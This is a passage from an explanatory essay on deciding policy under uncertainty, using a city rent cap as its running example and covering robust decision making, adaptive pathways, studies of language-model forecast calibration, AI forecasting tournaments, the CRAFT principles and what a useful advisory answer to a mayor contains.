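Planners have methods for policies with much longer horizons and more unknowns than the rent cap. In robust decision making, which researchers at the American institute RAND developed, analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. They simulate the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, such as different construction costs, interest rates and migration rates, and look for what the failures have in common. They might find that the rent cap does net harm mainly when interest rates are high and neighboring cities have no cap. They then change the plan to address that weakness, perhaps by exempting new buildings, and simulate it again. The results show officials which plans work under most conditions and the trade-offs of each.

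Planners who use adaptive policy pathways, a method associated with Dutch water management, also plan the order of decisions. They work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal and which measures could replace it. They choose early steps that keep later ones possible, and monitor a few indicators to decide when to switch. For example, a city might start with a rent cap that exempts new buildings, and plan to build public housing if private construction falls too far. It would need to reserve land now, because it couldn't build the public housing later if it had already sold every site.

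Both methods are limited to the possibilities that planners thought to include. If a simulation has no variable for repairs, running it ten thousand times won't show that landlords will stop repairing their buildings.

They also take time and money, and delay can harm people. If lost supply costs only $2 million a year, tenants lose $27 million in net benefits during the three-year trial in the table. Waiting would have been worse with leaded gasoline, which was poisoning children while officials deliberated. Frequent changes also do harm, since a developer who expects new rules every two years may not build.

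Lucas's argument supports announcing the conditions for revising a policy in advance, because investors can at least plan around them. But people can also try to trigger an announced condition. If the cap ends when permits fall below a certain number, developers who want it to end have a reason to delay their applications. The council could reduce this risk by using several indicators and having an outside evaluator judge why they changed, but the evaluator's discretion would make the rule less predictable.

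### Whether to trust a model's probabilities

The mayor could decide more easily if she knew how likely each part of the range was. If every cost between 2 and 20 were equally likely, the chance of a net gain would be 10/18, or 56%, but nothing in the example justifies that assumption. The case for the cap would be much stronger if an adviser whose past forecasts were well calibrated put the chance of a net gain at 90%. Forecasts are well calibrated when, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen.

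Results from late 2025 were poor. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market and scored their probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. About 40% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always answered 40% would score 0.24. The paper reports each model's skill relative to that:

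skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / 0.24)

Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive skill score, at 0.057, which means a Brier score of about 0.226. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst skill score, at −0.799, which means a Brier score of about 0.43. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the baseline uses the share of events that happened, which nobody knows beforehand. But GPT-5.2 also did far worse than answering 50% to everything, which would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

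In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that commercial models are overconfident on average, especially on hard questions, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Questions about indirect effects are among the hardest in policy, so we should expect models to be overconfident about them. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o on findings from published economics papers and report that its confidence was poorly calibrated when the true effect was mixed or not significant. It also seldom declined to answer when they removed the description of the setting.

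A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's lowered the model's confidence, despite the risk of flattery, and made that confidence more accurate. The mayor could try this by pasting the estimate into a new conversation as her own and asking how likely it is to be right.

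AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI programs, or bots, and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026, when the tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

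This is a good reason to ask models for probabilities, but an official with one chatbot doesn't have the team that nearly tied. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Lucas's distinction between forecasting and policy evaluation also applies here. Tournament questions typically ask what will happen, and a forecaster can often do well by knowing the usual rate of such events. The mayor needs to know what the cap would change, and she will never see the same city both with and without it. Vivalt's test comes closer to the mayor's question because it used measured effects of programs, and most of the models' ranges were about as reliable as they were meant to be. But most of those effects came from randomized trials, which seldom measure how builders across a whole city respond over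 time.

She can get more from a model by asking about something she can check. For example, she could ask, "What is the chance that permits fall by more than 20% within two years if we adopt the cap, and what is it if we don't?" She can compare the two probabilities now and later score the one for the option the city chooses. After a few dozen such questions, the city would know how far to trust the model on local matters.

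### The CRAFT principles

Good probabilities don't determine who is responsible for using them. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* gives policymakers five principles: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

Control means that officials decide what to use the model for, choose the model, data and computers instead of accepting a supplier's defaults, and stay able to do the work without it. Rigour means treating everything the model writes as unverified until somebody has checked it against original sources and experts have tested it. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to. Fairness means working out which people and ideas the model is likely to underrepresent and seeking them out elsewhere. Transparency means that officials disclose how they used the model, in more detail when it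 contributed to the substance than when it only corrected the grammar.

For the rent cap, fairness would require the mayor's staff to talk to small landlords and people still looking for an apartment, whose responses and losses are easiest to overlook. Accountability would require naming the person responsible for the range of $2 million to $20 million.

Rigour is harder to apply to indirect effects. Staff can check whether a study of another city found what the model reports, but they can't look up how many apartments their own city will lose. They can check the assumptions behind the estimate, so the model has to state those assumptions, though none of the five principles explicitly requires it.

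### What a good answer contains

A useful reply to the mayor, with invented figures, could be as short as this:

> A cap would save current tenants about $12 million a year. Developers would probably build less and some landlords would sell, which would cost other renters between $2 million and $20 million a year. The low figure assumes that new buildings are exempt and developers trust the exemption to last, while the high figure assumes they don't trust it. If the cost exceeds $12 million, which corresponds to a shortfall of about 600 apartments, the cap does more harm than good. The chance of that is roughly 35%, but most of the evidence comes from larger cities. We recommend a three-year cap that exempts new buildings and ends early if the shortfall reaches 600 apartments, with an outside evaluator comparing permits with those in similar cities every year. The council has to decide whether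 today's tenants should count for more than people still looking for a home.

The remark about larger cities matters because models sometimes apply a finding from one setting to another without qualification. Lee and colleagues had a model classify the errors in five models' explanations of wrong predictions. When the five models had read a finding from a related study, applying it this way was the most common error, occurring in 26% of these explanations.

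The last sentence of the reply separates a disagreement about values from uncertainty about facts. So far, the calculation has counted a dollar saved by a current tenant the same as a dollar lost by another renter. If the council thinks the tenant's dollar should count as $1.50, the savings are worth $18 million, and the cap is worth keeping if lost supply costs less than that. The calculation also leaves out landlords, who lose the $12 million that tenants save. A council member who counts their loss in full will see no net gain from the cap, however little the lost supply costs. Better data on construction would narrow the range of 2 to 20, but it wouldn't change any of these weights. An adviser should show the result under each weighting instead of choosing one without saying so.

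The mayor can tell a useful statement of uncertainty from a vague one by asking what result would prove it wrong. "The effects of rent control are complex and depend on local conditions" fails this test because it would be true whether lost supply cost nothing or $200 million. The range of $2 million to $20 million passes, since a loss of $30 million would refute it. A range of zero to $200 million would almost certainly be correct, but it would help her no more than the vague sentence. Replies that reach no verdict or recommend both options also fail unless they specify what evidence would decide the matter and who should collect it.
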